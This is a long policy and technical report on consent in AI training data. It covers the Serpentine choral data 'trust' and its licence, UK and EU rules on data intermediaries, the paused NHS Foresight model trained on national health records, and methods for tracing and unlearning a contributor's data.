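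Older data from any site that first objected after January 2025 can therefore remain in the training set, although retroactive filtering was supposed to remove such data. This includes sites whose owners first blocked AI crawlers when Cloudflare began asking new customers about them in July 2025. Common Crawl's registry of legal objections had been public for ten months when version 1.5 came out, but the developers do not mention using it.

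The developers excluded image sources only if they were on the existing list, which they had built from sites that supply a lot of text. A photo site with little text could therefore be missing from the list even if it had barred every AI crawler in 2024. The developers mention robots.txt filtering for one large image collection, MINT-1T, but not for another, Recap-DataComp-1B.

Some cut-off date is unavoidable, because a model takes months to train and the team cannot keep changing the data. Reusing the list also let the developers keep datasets they had already cleaned, and it makes the two versions easier to compare. But a fresh check shortly before training version 1.5 would have covered more than a year of additional objections. Collecting two million small text files is a minor job compared with training on thousands of processors, and Lawenda checked more sites than that for a single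 study.

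## The Choral Data Trust and consent through data intermediaries

Website owners and programmers who object to AI training usually act alone, and often only after someone has collected their work. An intermediary can ask people for permission first and negotiate with AI developers for the whole group. In 2024, fifteen British choirs joined an experiment of this kind and recorded songs two artists had written for training AI models.

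### What intermediaries owe their contributors

A British consultation paper, the UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026), lists six types of organisation that manage or share people's data for them:

| Type | What it does | What contributors can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Data wallet, or personal data store | Keeps one person's data in one place | A decision on each request for access |
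| Personal information management system | Combines data the person has already shared | Services that follow goals the person sets |
| Data union | Pools donated data and sells access to it | A share of the revenue |
| Data cooperative | Pools donated data and lets others analyse it | Findings that help members or a shared cause |
| Data trust | Pools data and manages members' data rights | A fiduciary duty to pursue members' aims |
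| Trusted research environment | Lets approved users analyse protected data in a secure system | Users take away results but not the data |

Only the description of a data trust mentions a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary must act loyally in someone else's interest, as a trustee does when managing money for a child. It must avoid conflicts of interest and may not profit from its position without permission. A data union may owe its members only what their contract promises, so it could sell their data to a buyer many of them dislike. Members of a data trust could challenge such a sale as disloyal.

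The types of data intermediary overlap in practice. The government lists Rodeo, an app for delivery couriers, as a cooperative, although Rodeo also charges businesses a commission. A research environment, such as the one at NHS England where researchers trained the health model Foresight, protects people mainly by controlling what leaves the system. It does not necessarily give patients a say in which projects go ahead.

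### Recordings made for training

Serpentine, a public art institution in London, invited the 15 community choirs to take part. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook suited to training a choral model and travelled to each choir to record it. Researchers at the French music institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI then trained models for the artists' exhibition *The Call*, which opened at Serpentine in autumn 2024. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024), the project team's own account and the fullest available, describes how the team tried to give the singers a collective say.

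The dataset has 483 recordings and takes up about 240 gigabytes, according to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card*. At each session, eight soloists wore individual microphones while other microphones recorded the whole choir. The dataset includes the mixed recordings and the separate track from each microphone.

The provenance records are much better than those of a web crawl. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* describes one label for the session, song and take, and another that marks the takes used to train IRCAM's model, so anyone with these labels can tell which of a choir's performances went into that model. However, the card lists both complete versions as unavailable and offers only a 5.8-gigabyte preview. It gives no checksums for confirming that a copy matches the original.

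### Who holds which rights

Under British law, singers have rights over recordings of their performances, separate from the copyright in the song. A soloist's voice can also identify the singer, so data protection law also applies. The project team dealt with the two kinds of right in separate documents.

In the Performance Rights Agreement, the singers use their performers' rights to set terms for anyone who later uses the recordings. The terms cover permitted uses and users, security, credit and payment. The Data Rights Mandate lets soloists authorise an intermediary to exercise their data protection rights. That intermediary, a company belonging to Serpentine, can license the recordings to people who train AI models and is responsible for enforcing the terms.

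This arrangement is more a set of contracts than a legal trust. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "trust" in quotation marks, and Ding and colleagues do not mention a fiduciary duty. English law often treats people who act on someone else's behalf as fiduciaries, so the company may still owe the soloists such a duty, but the soloists might have to go to court to establish it.

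It is unclear which company the singers would sue. Ding and colleagues name Serpentine LLC as the intermediary, while the dataset card names SG Commerce Limited. The singers' agreements presumably show which company is responsible, but an outsider cannot tell from these two documents.

### The steward and the singers' votes

Jennifer Ding, the data steward, was the choirs' main contact. She held online meetings to explain how the models would work and to find out where the singers wanted more information or influence. Many disliked hearing their singing described as "data", and some called the word "dehumanising".

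The team then surveyed the singers. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their recordings, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Over 92% wanted credit for their choir, and 34% wanted it for themselves. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would not have distinguished the artists, whom the singers had met, from unknown future users.

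The number of people who answered is uncertain. Ding and colleagues report "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", which would be more than 1,500, but they also write that the project had hundreds of singers. Perhaps they received just over 100 responses in total, with some from every choir.

The team gathered views on the licence terms with Polis, an online tool that has people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike. The 37 voters fell into three groups. Two groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. About 90% of voters agreed to share the recordings with users who follow the licence, and about 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing that credits the choirs and keeps the same terms.

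Thirty-seven people are a small minority of the singers, and singers with strong views were probably more likely to vote. The vote was also advisory. Ding and colleagues planned to use the results in negotiations with AI developers, but they describe no way for the choirs to veto a deal or replace the steward.

### What trainers receive

The standard licence from Serpentine (2025) lets trainers use the recordings for an agreed period, and Serpentine can revoke the licence. Trainers may use the recordings and the resulting models privately or for their own non-commercial art, education or research. Anyone who wants to use them commercially has to ask Serpentine, which can refuse or add conditions.

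Trainers must store the recordings securely, credit them in public uses and not pass them on. They must release any model they publish under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA, which lets others share and adapt the model for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and keep the same licence on their versions.

These terms follow the vote fairly closely, though for the recordings they are stricter than the majority wanted. Ding and colleagues had concluded that the dataset itself would suit CC BY-NC-SA, which would have allowed recipients to pass it on. Serpentine's ban on redistribution is closer to what the two cautious groups wanted.

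Enforcement is weaker. The licence requires trainers to follow a code of conduct, but the published text has only the placeholder "[URL]" where the link to the code should be. The licence does not require trainers to report what they have built or let Serpentine inspect their systems. It forbids them to use a soloist's track on its own, although the complete dataset contains those tracks as separate files. Serpentine collects the contact details of people who download the preview, so it knows whom to ask, but it would probably learn of a violation only if someone published the result or complained.

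### If a choir leaves after training

Suppose a choir wants to leave a year after a university has trained a model on the recordings. Serpentine could easily find the choir's performances by their session labels. How far a removal goes would depend on where the data is:

| Where the data is | What happens if the choir leaves |
|---|---|
| Serpentine's master copy | Serpentine can delete the choir's sessions, but Ding and colleagues describe no procedure for leaving |
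| The university's copy | The university must delete the whole dataset if its licence ends |
| The university's model | The licence does not require the university to delete or retrain it |
| Published copies of the model | Recipients keep their Creative Commons licence |

The university's licence ends automatically if Serpentine loses the right to grant it. The licence does not cover a partial loss, so one choir's departure might end the university's permission to use all 15 choirs' recordings. Serpentine could avoid this by issuing a new licence for the other 14, but the university would first have to accept that the old one had ended.

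It is also unclear whether the university could keep using its model. Its permission to use the model under the licence would end, but the licence does not restrict anything that would be lawful without permission. The university could argue that running a finished model does not copy the recordings and therefore needs no licence.

Serpentine can withdraw the permission it gives trainers, but it requires them to release their models to the public under a Creative Commons licence, which nobody can revoke for people who follow its terms. The singers got a guarantee that published models will stay non-commercial, but they cannot have those models recalled if they later change their minds.

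If a soloist leaves without the others, Serpentine can delete the track from the soloist's own microphone, but the voice will still be in the recordings of the whole choir.

The developer of a small choral model might be able to promise to retrain it without a departing choir's data, since the dataset is tiny compared with a web crawl. Alternatively, the developer could build the model with separable parts that can be disconnected when a contributor leaves. Serpentine's standard licence requires neither approach. The licence dates from January 2025, after the exhibition opened, so a different agreement presumably covers the models in *The Call*.

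### Consent to training without control of the model

In September, *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) made this gap its main criticism. The paper distinguishes three layers at which artists can control their work: storage (where the files are and who can reach them), circulation (licences, payment and the right to withdraw) and learning (training and what happens to the model afterwards).

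In their view, creative communities have working arrangements for storage and circulation, and in several cases for consent to training, but hardly any for the finished model. The choirs agreed to training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition.

The criticism is slightly too broad on the terms of circulation. The Polis vote covered future uses of both the recordings and the model, and Serpentine's licence requires non-commercial terms for any model a trainer publishes. The singers therefore had some influence over circulation, but only in advance and as advice. If a trainer now wanted to adapt a choral model for a commercial music app, the standard licence would leave the decision to Serpentine.

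Member ownership would not solve this by itself. Perry and colleagues also discuss the TRANSFER Data Trust, a member-owned cooperative formed when a gallery closed in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the members vote every quarter on who looks after the collection. They can withdraw work from the archive, but not from a model trained on it. Perry and colleagues want contributors to be able to set terms for withdrawing work from a model too, and list how to do this as an open problem.

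A choir could have more say than it has now, even without a technical solution. The intermediary could keep ownership of any model trained on the recordings, license it for a year at a time and ask the choirs before each renewal. Trainers who had paid for the computing would probably find this unattractive, so a group of choirs would need recordings that trainers could not easily get elsewhere.

### Three barriers in Britain

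Serpentine's project involved hundreds of singers and needed a steward, curators, lawyers and academic partners. Ding and colleagues ask how such a body could build trust and account for different preferences in a much larger group. The UK government's consultation suggests that intermediaries face problems well before they reach that size.

One barrier to using intermediaries is that British data protection law does not explicitly say people can have someone else exercise their rights to obtain, move, correct or erase their personal data, or to object to its use. It does explicitly let people have someone else complain to the regulator or seek compensation for them. Organisations that hold data cite this gap when they reject requests from intermediaries.

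The gap could affect the choirs too. The Data Rights Mandate is supposed to let Serpentine exercise the soloists' data rights, including erasure, but a company could dispute Serpentine's authority to do so. Serpentine can rely on its licence with its own trainers, but it has no contract with a company that got the recordings from somebody else, so in that case it would have to depend on the mandate.

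The government also found that organisations holding data are reluctant to cooperate. Some are unsure how to check that a request is genuine, and many benefit from keeping the data to themselves. The third barrier is that few people know intermediaries exist. These barriers reinforce one another, because rejected requests make a service less useful, and a service with few users has little money or influence to challenge rejections.

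The consultation sets out seven options. Changing the law so that people can clearly delegate all their data rights would directly address the legal barrier, but the government doubts that this would create much trust by itself. A register or licensing scheme would help companies recognise genuine intermediaries, though it could burden newcomers. The mildest option is new guidance from the data protection regulator, whose earlier guidance did not have the desired effect on companies. The government promised to consider the responses before settling its proposals and to give an update "in due course".

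Most of the paper concerns portability, the right to move personal data from one organisation to another. Better portability would help a data union collect its members' shopping records, but it would do little for someone whose blog is in Common Crawl, because anyone can already copy the blog. That person would benefit more from a clear right to have an intermediary object or request erasure on their behalf, which only some of the options would provide.

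The government's examples also suggest that data trusts are rare in AI training. The government describes one, the Roberta Data Trust for health data on pregnancy loss, as still in development. Another, in Brixham, intends to manage residents' data rights and works on matters such as local services and energy use. The third, Worker Info Exchange, requests data for gig workers so that they can challenge unfair decisions. The government does not mention any of them licensing data to AI developers. Its three examples may not cover every trust, but it would probably have included a prominent one that licenses data to AI developers if it knew of one.

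### The EU's register and the Digital Omnibus

The EU adopted rules for intermediaries in its Data Governance Act of 2022. According to a draft from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act covers access to protected data held by public bodies, services that help people and companies share data, and data altruism organisations, which collect data that people or businesses give without payment for a public purpose.

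Under the EU's Data Governance Act, companies must notify a national authority before offering a data-sharing service. They can also ask the authority to confirm that they follow the rules, which lets them display a common logo. When they help individuals exercise their data rights, they must act in those people's best interest, which is close to a fiduciary duty. But the Act's definition of these services excludes those that focus on copyright-protected content, so an EU version of the choirs' intermediary might not qualify.

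The British consultation paper says an official EU-wide register would probably help companies recognise genuine intermediaries. This is reasonable, but the paper cites no measurement of whether registration has made companies more cooperative or attracted more users.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) presents the package as a way to cut the cost of compliance without lowering standards. The rules on intermediaries and data altruism would move into a new chapter of another law, the Data Act, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

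The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that registration would become voluntary and that only registered providers could use the official label. According to the British paper, a business would no longer need a separate legal entity for its intermediary service, and the planned rulebook for data altruism organisations would disappear.

*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that the label could end up existing in name only, because the proposal weakens the link between registration and enforceable safeguards. A voluntary label could still work if contributors looked for it, but the British evidence on public awareness suggests that most would not. The change to company structure may matter more. If a company both runs an intermediary and trains AI models, making the intermediary a separate legal entity makes it harder for the company to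 use members' data for its own products.

None of this was law by late October 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The final version may differ from the Commission's, because a joint draft from two of Parliament's committees contained new rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

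White reports that the member states also want the package to streamline the rules for AI training, which could affect intermediaries even more. If trainers need people's consent less often, there will be less demand for intermediaries that offer to obtain it. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that critics call the planned change a "blanket permission". She wrote in early October that the political groups in Parliament were still far apart on the package.

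### Can a trustee get better terms?

The case for a trustee is that it can act for hundreds of singers and try to do what one chorister cannot, such as hire a lawyer, compare offers and keep track of what a model's trainer does. Artnet News reported that Serpentine, when planning the project, argued for a market in which artists "pool their interests together". The licence has terms that a single singer would have struggled to obtain, such as credit for the choirs and deletion of the recordings when the licence ends.

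The project was a weak test of bargaining because the first users were artists whom Serpentine had commissioned, working with invited partners. Nobody has shown that the choirs could get the same terms from a large AI company that wanted their recordings for a commercial product. The argument about monitoring has even less support, because the standard licence gives Serpentine no right to inspect anything.

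Funding is a serious difficulty for data intermediaries. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* reports that the choirs' project relied on an arts institution, a public research grant and several partners, including King's College London and two legal firms. An intermediary that has to support itself may earn very little from personal data. Britain's competition regulator estimated that if another 50,000 to 100,000 people used a tool for exporting their Google search data, the benefits would be about £1 million a year. That is £10 to £20 per person a year, including the value of time saved, and an intermediary would have to cover staff and security from only part of that amount. The estimate does not cover training data, which may be worth more if it is rare.

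Each source of funding also creates its own pressure. A commission on sales rewards a trustee for approving more of them, while a grant can run out. AI companies may be willing to pay, but they are also the companies the trustee negotiates with. Microsoft and OpenAI fund Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, according to the website Data Stewards, while a foundation and public donations support TRANSFER. If AI companies fund a trust, its contributors would have good reason to ask who can dismiss the trustee, though the funding does not prove that the companies influence decisions.

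Serpentine had a conflict of interest even without such money. It put on the exhibition, which needed the recordings, and its company acted for the singers who supplied them. Ding and colleagues call the steward independent, but Ding led the experiment with Serpentine's Victoria Ivanova. Very few singers objected to the artists' model in the survey, so there is no sign there that they felt misused. In a dispute over money or withdrawal, they would still be better off with a trustee whom the choirs appoint and can remove.

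The hardest problem is data that is already public. The choirs made new recordings, so a trainer who wants the full set of separate tracks has to go to Serpentine. A group of bloggers has nothing comparable to withhold, because their posts are already in Common Crawl and in datasets built from it. A legal exception may also let a trainer use data without permission.

An intermediary could still object for many people at once, as the News/Media Alliance did through Common Crawl's opt-out registry. But a threat to withdraw data only works if losing it would matter to the trainer. Fan and colleagues found in experiments that leaving out news publishers made little difference to a small model, but leaving out medical sites somewhat weakened its answers on medicine. Doctors and patients might therefore have more bargaining power than bloggers, if trainers could not find the same knowledge on other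 sites.

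## Foresight and a model trained on national health records

Unlike the singers in Serpentine's project, patients in England could not refuse to take part in Foresight, an AI model that researchers trained on the health records of about 57 million people. NHS England, the public body that runs England's health service, keeps these records in a secure research environment. In 2025 family doctors' organisations objected that their part of the data was for Covid-19 research only, and NHS England paused the project.

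### Medical histories as tokens

The training data runs from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, while *UK AI 2025*, a set of slides by one of the researchers (Ellershaw, 2025), gives about 8 billion events from eight datasets. The events include GP visits, hospital admissions, emergency attendances and vaccinations, according to pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*.

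Doctors and hospitals record most of these events as standard codes. The researchers, from University College London and King's College London, turned each patient's codes into a sequence of tokens, as Ellershaw explains on a poster. A sequence might contain a diabetes diagnosis, a prescription and a hospital admission. The model learns to predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. The team used Meta's open model Llama 2, according to Ball (2025) in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*.

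### Records collected for the pandemic

The dispute is about the GP records. In 2020 the government directed the NHS to collect coded records from GP practices to help with the pandemic. That direction was the legal authority for the collection, so nobody asked patients for consent. *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of an NHS England panel that reviews requests for NHS data, describes the dataset as "for COVID-19 related purposes only".

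Patients in England can object to uses of their data beyond their own care by asking their GP practice not to share their record or by registering a National Data Opt-out, which covers confidential information from the whole health service. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, wrote in its complaint *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that the pandemic dataset left out people who had objected through their GP. ZME Science reported that these people's hospital and vaccination records could still go into the model.

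NHS England did not apply the National Data Opt-out to the pandemic dataset. Even medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic work, under an exception for emergencies. For Foresight, the decision was therefore justified only if the project was Covid-19 research.

The claim has some support. The project's official title is "Foresight: a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) mentioned the restriction to Covid-19 research when the project was launched, three weeks before the pause. But the publicity promised forecasts of heart attacks and new diagnoses in general, and NHS England lists uses beyond Covid-19 among the team's next aims. Foresight is designed to be general, since it is trained to predict 40,000 kinds of event. The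 restriction limits how researchers may use it but has little effect on what it learns.

Under the data protection principle of purpose limitation, an organisation should use personal data only for the purposes it stated when it collected the data, or for compatible ones. The law normally treats research with proper safeguards as compatible, so the doctors had a stronger argument in the narrower promise that came with the GP dataset.

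### Who approved the project

Foresight did not have its own agreement with NHS England. It was one project under a data sharing agreement from 2020 with a group of universities, for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which belongs to the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), led the programme. A health minister set out the approvals in a parliamentary answer (Merron (2025), in *Medical Records*):

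| Body | What it reviewed | Did it review Foresight? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent group advising on data releases | The agreement, several times from 2020 to 2022 | No |
| Professional Advisory Group, which speaks for GPs | The agreement, in June 2020 and July 2021 | No |
| Advisory Group for Data | Nothing, though NHS England informed it of an amendment in February 2024 | No |
| The programme's own oversight committee | Each project | Yes |

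The oversight committee included a representative of NHS England or its predecessor, so NHS England had a part in the decision. But the GPs' advisers last looked at the agreement about two years before Foresight began in 2023.

The committee kept a list of projects and reported to NHS England every quarter. Merron could use the April 2025 report to name 71 projects and give the status of each. The public record was less complete. medConfidential found that the agreement's entry in NHS England's official register of data uses did not describe Foresight. The Data Science Centre's website had a summary, but a patient would have had to know about the centre to look there.

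It was also unclear who was responsible for the data. In data protection law, the data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The Advisory Group's minutes list 16 universities as controllers and HDR UK only as the applicant. A patient who wanted to object to Foresight would have found it very hard to work out whom to contact.

### The doctors' objection

The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England saying it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of the project, according to Patient Safety Learning, and questioned whether the use of the data was lawful. The RCGP (2025) was worried that data had gone "beyond its scope" to train an AI program. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's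 Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025, three weeks after its launch. It defended its "strict governance and controls" and said its data protection officer would review the project, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data heard on 5 June that no new projects could start under the agreement.

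A week later, NHS England sent the Advisory Group for Data eight other projects that were already in the programme's own approval process. The group supported four. A majority of its members did not support the other four, mostly because Covid-19 was not central enough or the project was too broad. One of these, a study of emergency visits for dental problems, had Covid-19 in its title. The group also advised the controllers to state clearly in each application any plan to build models, and to track how people use the models afterwards.

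This is the best evidence that the programme had come to interpret "Covid-19 purposes" more loosely than outside reviewers would, but it is indirect because the group never assessed Foresight itself.

### The regulator and the project's status

The ICO looked into the matter, but little of what it found is public. In September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests. The fullest account is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a critic of the project. According to medConfidential, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project and found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller. medConfidential says the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's own rules.

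If this account is accurate, the ICO settled the question of purpose in the researchers' favour, though medConfidential complains that the ICO relied on NHS England, which relied on HDR UK's assurances. The group also disputes the finding about HDR UK. The researchers' August 2026 preprint about Foresight tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK first, and credits a leader of the programme with "coordinated approvals". That shows HDR UK was involved in granting access, but an organisation can handle applications without being the controller.

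Foresight was still paused after the preprint appeared. The team had not submitted the project for approval through the normal process, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

Meanwhile, the government has widened the permitted uses of the GP dataset. New directions allow approved studies to receive the records of patients who have given explicit consent (NHS England, 2026). This would suit studies that recruit volunteers, but Foresight does not have explicit consent from the 57 million people whose records it was trained on.

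### What the secure environment controls

NHS England controls access much more tightly than any web archive does. Only approved researchers can use the data or query the model, and the data and the model stay inside the environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied the computing, but NHS England states that neither could see the records, the model or its outputs. Researchers who want to take out a result, such as a table of error rates, must first submit it for a check that it reveals nothing about individuals.

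By the time of the pause, the team had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full training set, and had measured how well they predicted the effects of Covid-19. It had not yet asked to export any of these results, according to a passage medConfidential quotes from the preprint. So no supporting figures had gone through the output check when NHS England wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

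A trained model is harder to check than a table. Staff can remove a row that describes only three patients, but they cannot read several gigabytes of weights to see whether the model has memorised someone's history. NHS England has therefore kept the model within its own systems, which is the sensible choice. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, called protecting privacy in such models an "unsolved scientific problem" and recommended that they stay under strict NHS control.

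Keeping everything in one place also let NHS England enforce the pause by closing access, whereas Hugging Face cannot recall copies of The Stack.

But tight control of access does not settle whether the use was proper. Even if a perfect log showed which researcher opened which table and when, every entry could be for an authorised person doing work that patients had never heard of. The log could help with narrower disputes, such as whether the team used the NHS's improved ethnicity dataset. medConfidential notes that the preprint discusses ethnicity at length but does not list that dataset among its sources, and it alleges that every project in the programme could use all of the programme's data. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team used the dataset, but NHS England could check if its logs are detailed enough.

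### Taking one patient out

If a patient wants her records removed from Foresight's training data, the researchers cannot look her up, because NHS England has replaced her name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a pseudonym. NHS England would have to match her to her pseudonym, which it can presumably do because it created the pseudonyms, and then delete her rows from each dataset.

A patient can still be identified from a pseudonymised record. medConfidential gives the example of a mother of three, whose children's birth dates remain in her record as maternity events. Roughly 1,500 women give birth in England on an average day. Even if all the women who gave birth on the same day as her first delivery had two more children, each within about three years of the last, only one or two would share her second date, and almost certainly none would share all three. Anyone with access to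 the data who knew the three dates could find her, then use the pseudonym to find the rest of her history. ICO guidance therefore treats pseudonymised data as personal data, although the British Heart Foundation called the Foresight data "anonymous".

Deleting a patient's records from the training data would not change the weights of the trained model. The researchers could retrain the model without those records, so ZME Science slightly overstated the problem when it reported that removing a person from a trained model is impossible. To reduce the computing needed, they could collect removal requests and retrain occasionally, or try unlearning. They cannot retrain while the project is paused, though NHS England could delete the model.

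If NHS England retrained or deleted Foresight, the removal would be unusually complete, because the environment holds the only copies. But the woman would have to rely on NHS England's assurance that it had done so. She cannot query the model to test whether it still reflects her history, because the rule that protects her from other people's queries also applies to her. An independent auditor working inside the environment could run the test for her.

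### Public benefit and the missing notice

The researchers mainly argue that a model meant to serve the whole population has to be trained on data from the whole population. Chris Tomlinson, one of the project's leaders, told pharmaphorum that national data represents minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. Early warning of heart attacks could save lives, and an opt-in system would leave out people who never got round to answering.

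An opt-out is a smaller threat to the data. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 570 patients among 57 million, and if 5% of them left at random, about 540 would remain. The main danger of an opt-out is selection bias, where the people who leave differ from those who stay. If people with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis opted out far more often than others, the model would learn less about them and might predict their health poorly. The data already has such a bias, because people who objected through their GP appear to have hospital records but no GP history.

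Mistrust can also lead patients to opt out of sharing their data. In September 2026 a health minister told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that works for the NHS, was driving opt-outs, with roughly 60,000 more in four months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). That is equivalent to about 0.1% of the people in Foresight's data, and the opt-outs had nothing to do with Foresight, but they show that patients react to how the NHS handles their records. Researchers who worry about selection bias therefore have their own reason to avoid surprising patients.

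Patients had little chance to learn about Foresight before its launch. NHS England tells GP practices to publish a notice about the pandemic dataset on their websites, and its suggested wording refers to "vital COVID-19 planning and research". Patients would not have guessed from that phrase that someone was training a generative model on the data.

The objection is therefore mainly to the lack of notice and review. medConfidential itself wrote that the project "could have been done safely" under the agreed processes. NHS England could have announced the plan, sent it to the Advisory Group and the GPs' advisers, and applied the National Data Opt-out. These steps might have delayed the project by some months and left it with fewer records, but it has now been paused for well over a year.

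Doctors, not patients, got the project stopped. They had standing to object partly because each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), an essay by a GP trainee, describes a proposal to shift control over patient records from clinicians to politicians, which could leave GPs with less power to challenge similar projects in future.

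## Removing a contributor's data after training

When a contributor withdraws after training, the trainer has to find every record from that person and then remove the records' influence from the model. NHS England can find a patient's records in Foresight's training data because it created the pseudonyms, but most trainers have no key linking records to people. Software can find the records fairly cheaply if the trainer installed it before building the dataset. Removing their influence is usually either expensive or unreliable, and it is often unclear whether the law requires it.

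### Finding the records

Suppose an editor of Chinese Wikipedia asks a developer to remove their work. Wikipedia's edit history names the editor, but ordinary software for preparing training data drops the name. OriginBlame, the provenance software that Xue published in July 2026, keeps the name.

OriginBlame stores a list of authors, a list of sources with their licences and authors, and an entry for every record in the finished training file. Each entry has a digest of the record's text and a link to its sources. The developer adds one command to the data pipeline, just before the step that saves each cleaned record, so the digest matches the text used in training. If somebody edits the file later, the digests of the changed records no longer match, and OriginBlame searches for the old record closest in meaning to each one. Xue tested this by editing 10% of the records, deleting 5% and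 adding 5%. The software restored the links for 96 to 98% of them.

Tokenising and packing would normally break this chain, so OriginBlame also records each document's token count, in order. If the first three documents have 400, 650 and 300 tokens and the editor wrote the third, the editor's text is tokens 1,051 to 1,350.

When an editor withdraws, the trainer marks their name once. OriginBlame then follows the links from author to source to record and produces a list of the records to forget. On 220,000 pages with 712 million tokens, looking up an author took less than a tenth of a second.

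Without that list, removing the data of the editor with 99 records in Xue's test would have meant deleting the whole dataset. Deleting whole files can also remove more than necessary. In a sample of 1,000 source files from the Linux operating system, removing every file that Linus Torvalds had worked on would delete nine times as many lines as necessary. Across about 44,000 files, it would delete 1.3 times as many as necessary.

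OriginBlame's overhead varies more than expected from the Wikipedia tests. On the Linux files, OriginBlame slowed one framework by up to 41%, because the files are small and quick to process, but slowed the other by at most 1%. On the Wikipedia data, it increased storage by 23 to 33%. This overhead applies only to data preparation, so it is small compared with the resources needed to train a large model.

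To honour later removal requests, the trainer has to keep a file that links names and email addresses to training records. Xue suggests replacing the names and addresses with codes and storing the encrypted key separately. OriginBlame also finds only what it has linked to the editor, so it misses a paragraph that another website copied without credit.

Removing a contributor's data does not help someone whom other people have written about. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, point out that many people who might ask for removal cannot see the training data and can only describe what they want the model to forget. Such requests are hard to define. For example, if a politician asks a developer to remove everything about them, it is unclear whether that includes the laws they helped to pass.

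### What removal has to achieve

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined successful unlearning by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if training with a contributor's records and then unlearning them produces each possible model with the same probability as training without them from the start.

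Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Let P_retrain(R) be the probability that training without the records produces a model in some set R, and let P_unlearn(R) be the same probability for the unlearned model. The definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work requires, for every set R:

P_retrain(R) ≤ e^ε · P_unlearn(R) + δ

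P_unlearn(R) ≤ e^ε · P_retrain(R) + δ

The tolerance ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra gap. Suppose 20% of retrained models could complete a certain sentence from the editor's article. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, the definition allows between about 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models to be able to complete it. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that retraining from scratch meets the definition with both tolerances at zero.

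Neither definition requires the model to lose its information about the subject. If the editor wrote one of many articles about Beethoven, a model retrained without it will still be able to answer questions about Beethoven. If the editor wrote the only text about a small village, the retrained model probably won't be able to answer questions about the village. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the effect of particular records and reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole topic or behaviour. A contributor who withdraws can reasonably expect untraining. The politician wants unlearning, which even a perfect retraining run without the politician's own writing would not provide.

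Removing data perfectly, known as exact unlearning, can also compromise the privacy of people whose data remains. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) cites a proof that, for one specially constructed task, a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all of the remaining data, although the task could be solved privately if nobody asked for deletion. This is a theoretical worst case, but it means that exact unlearning does not guarantee privacy.

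### Retraining, replaying and sharding

Full retraining on the remaining records is simple, but for a large language model it means repeating months of work on thousands of processors. Developers can instead collect requests and handle them all in the next training run, as Foresight's researchers could do, but the current model stays in use until then.

A method that needs less computation than full retraining is to restart from a copy of the model saved before training reached the editor's text. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged every step of a training run, then replayed the run with blanks in place of the deleted records. The replayed model matched one from a separate run without those records in all 2,775,208,960 weights. The match is exact only if the separate run also leaves the blanks in place, because closing them up changes the batches and produces slightly different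 weights. X also started from existing models and logged only the additional training, so the method could not remove anything the models had learned earlier.

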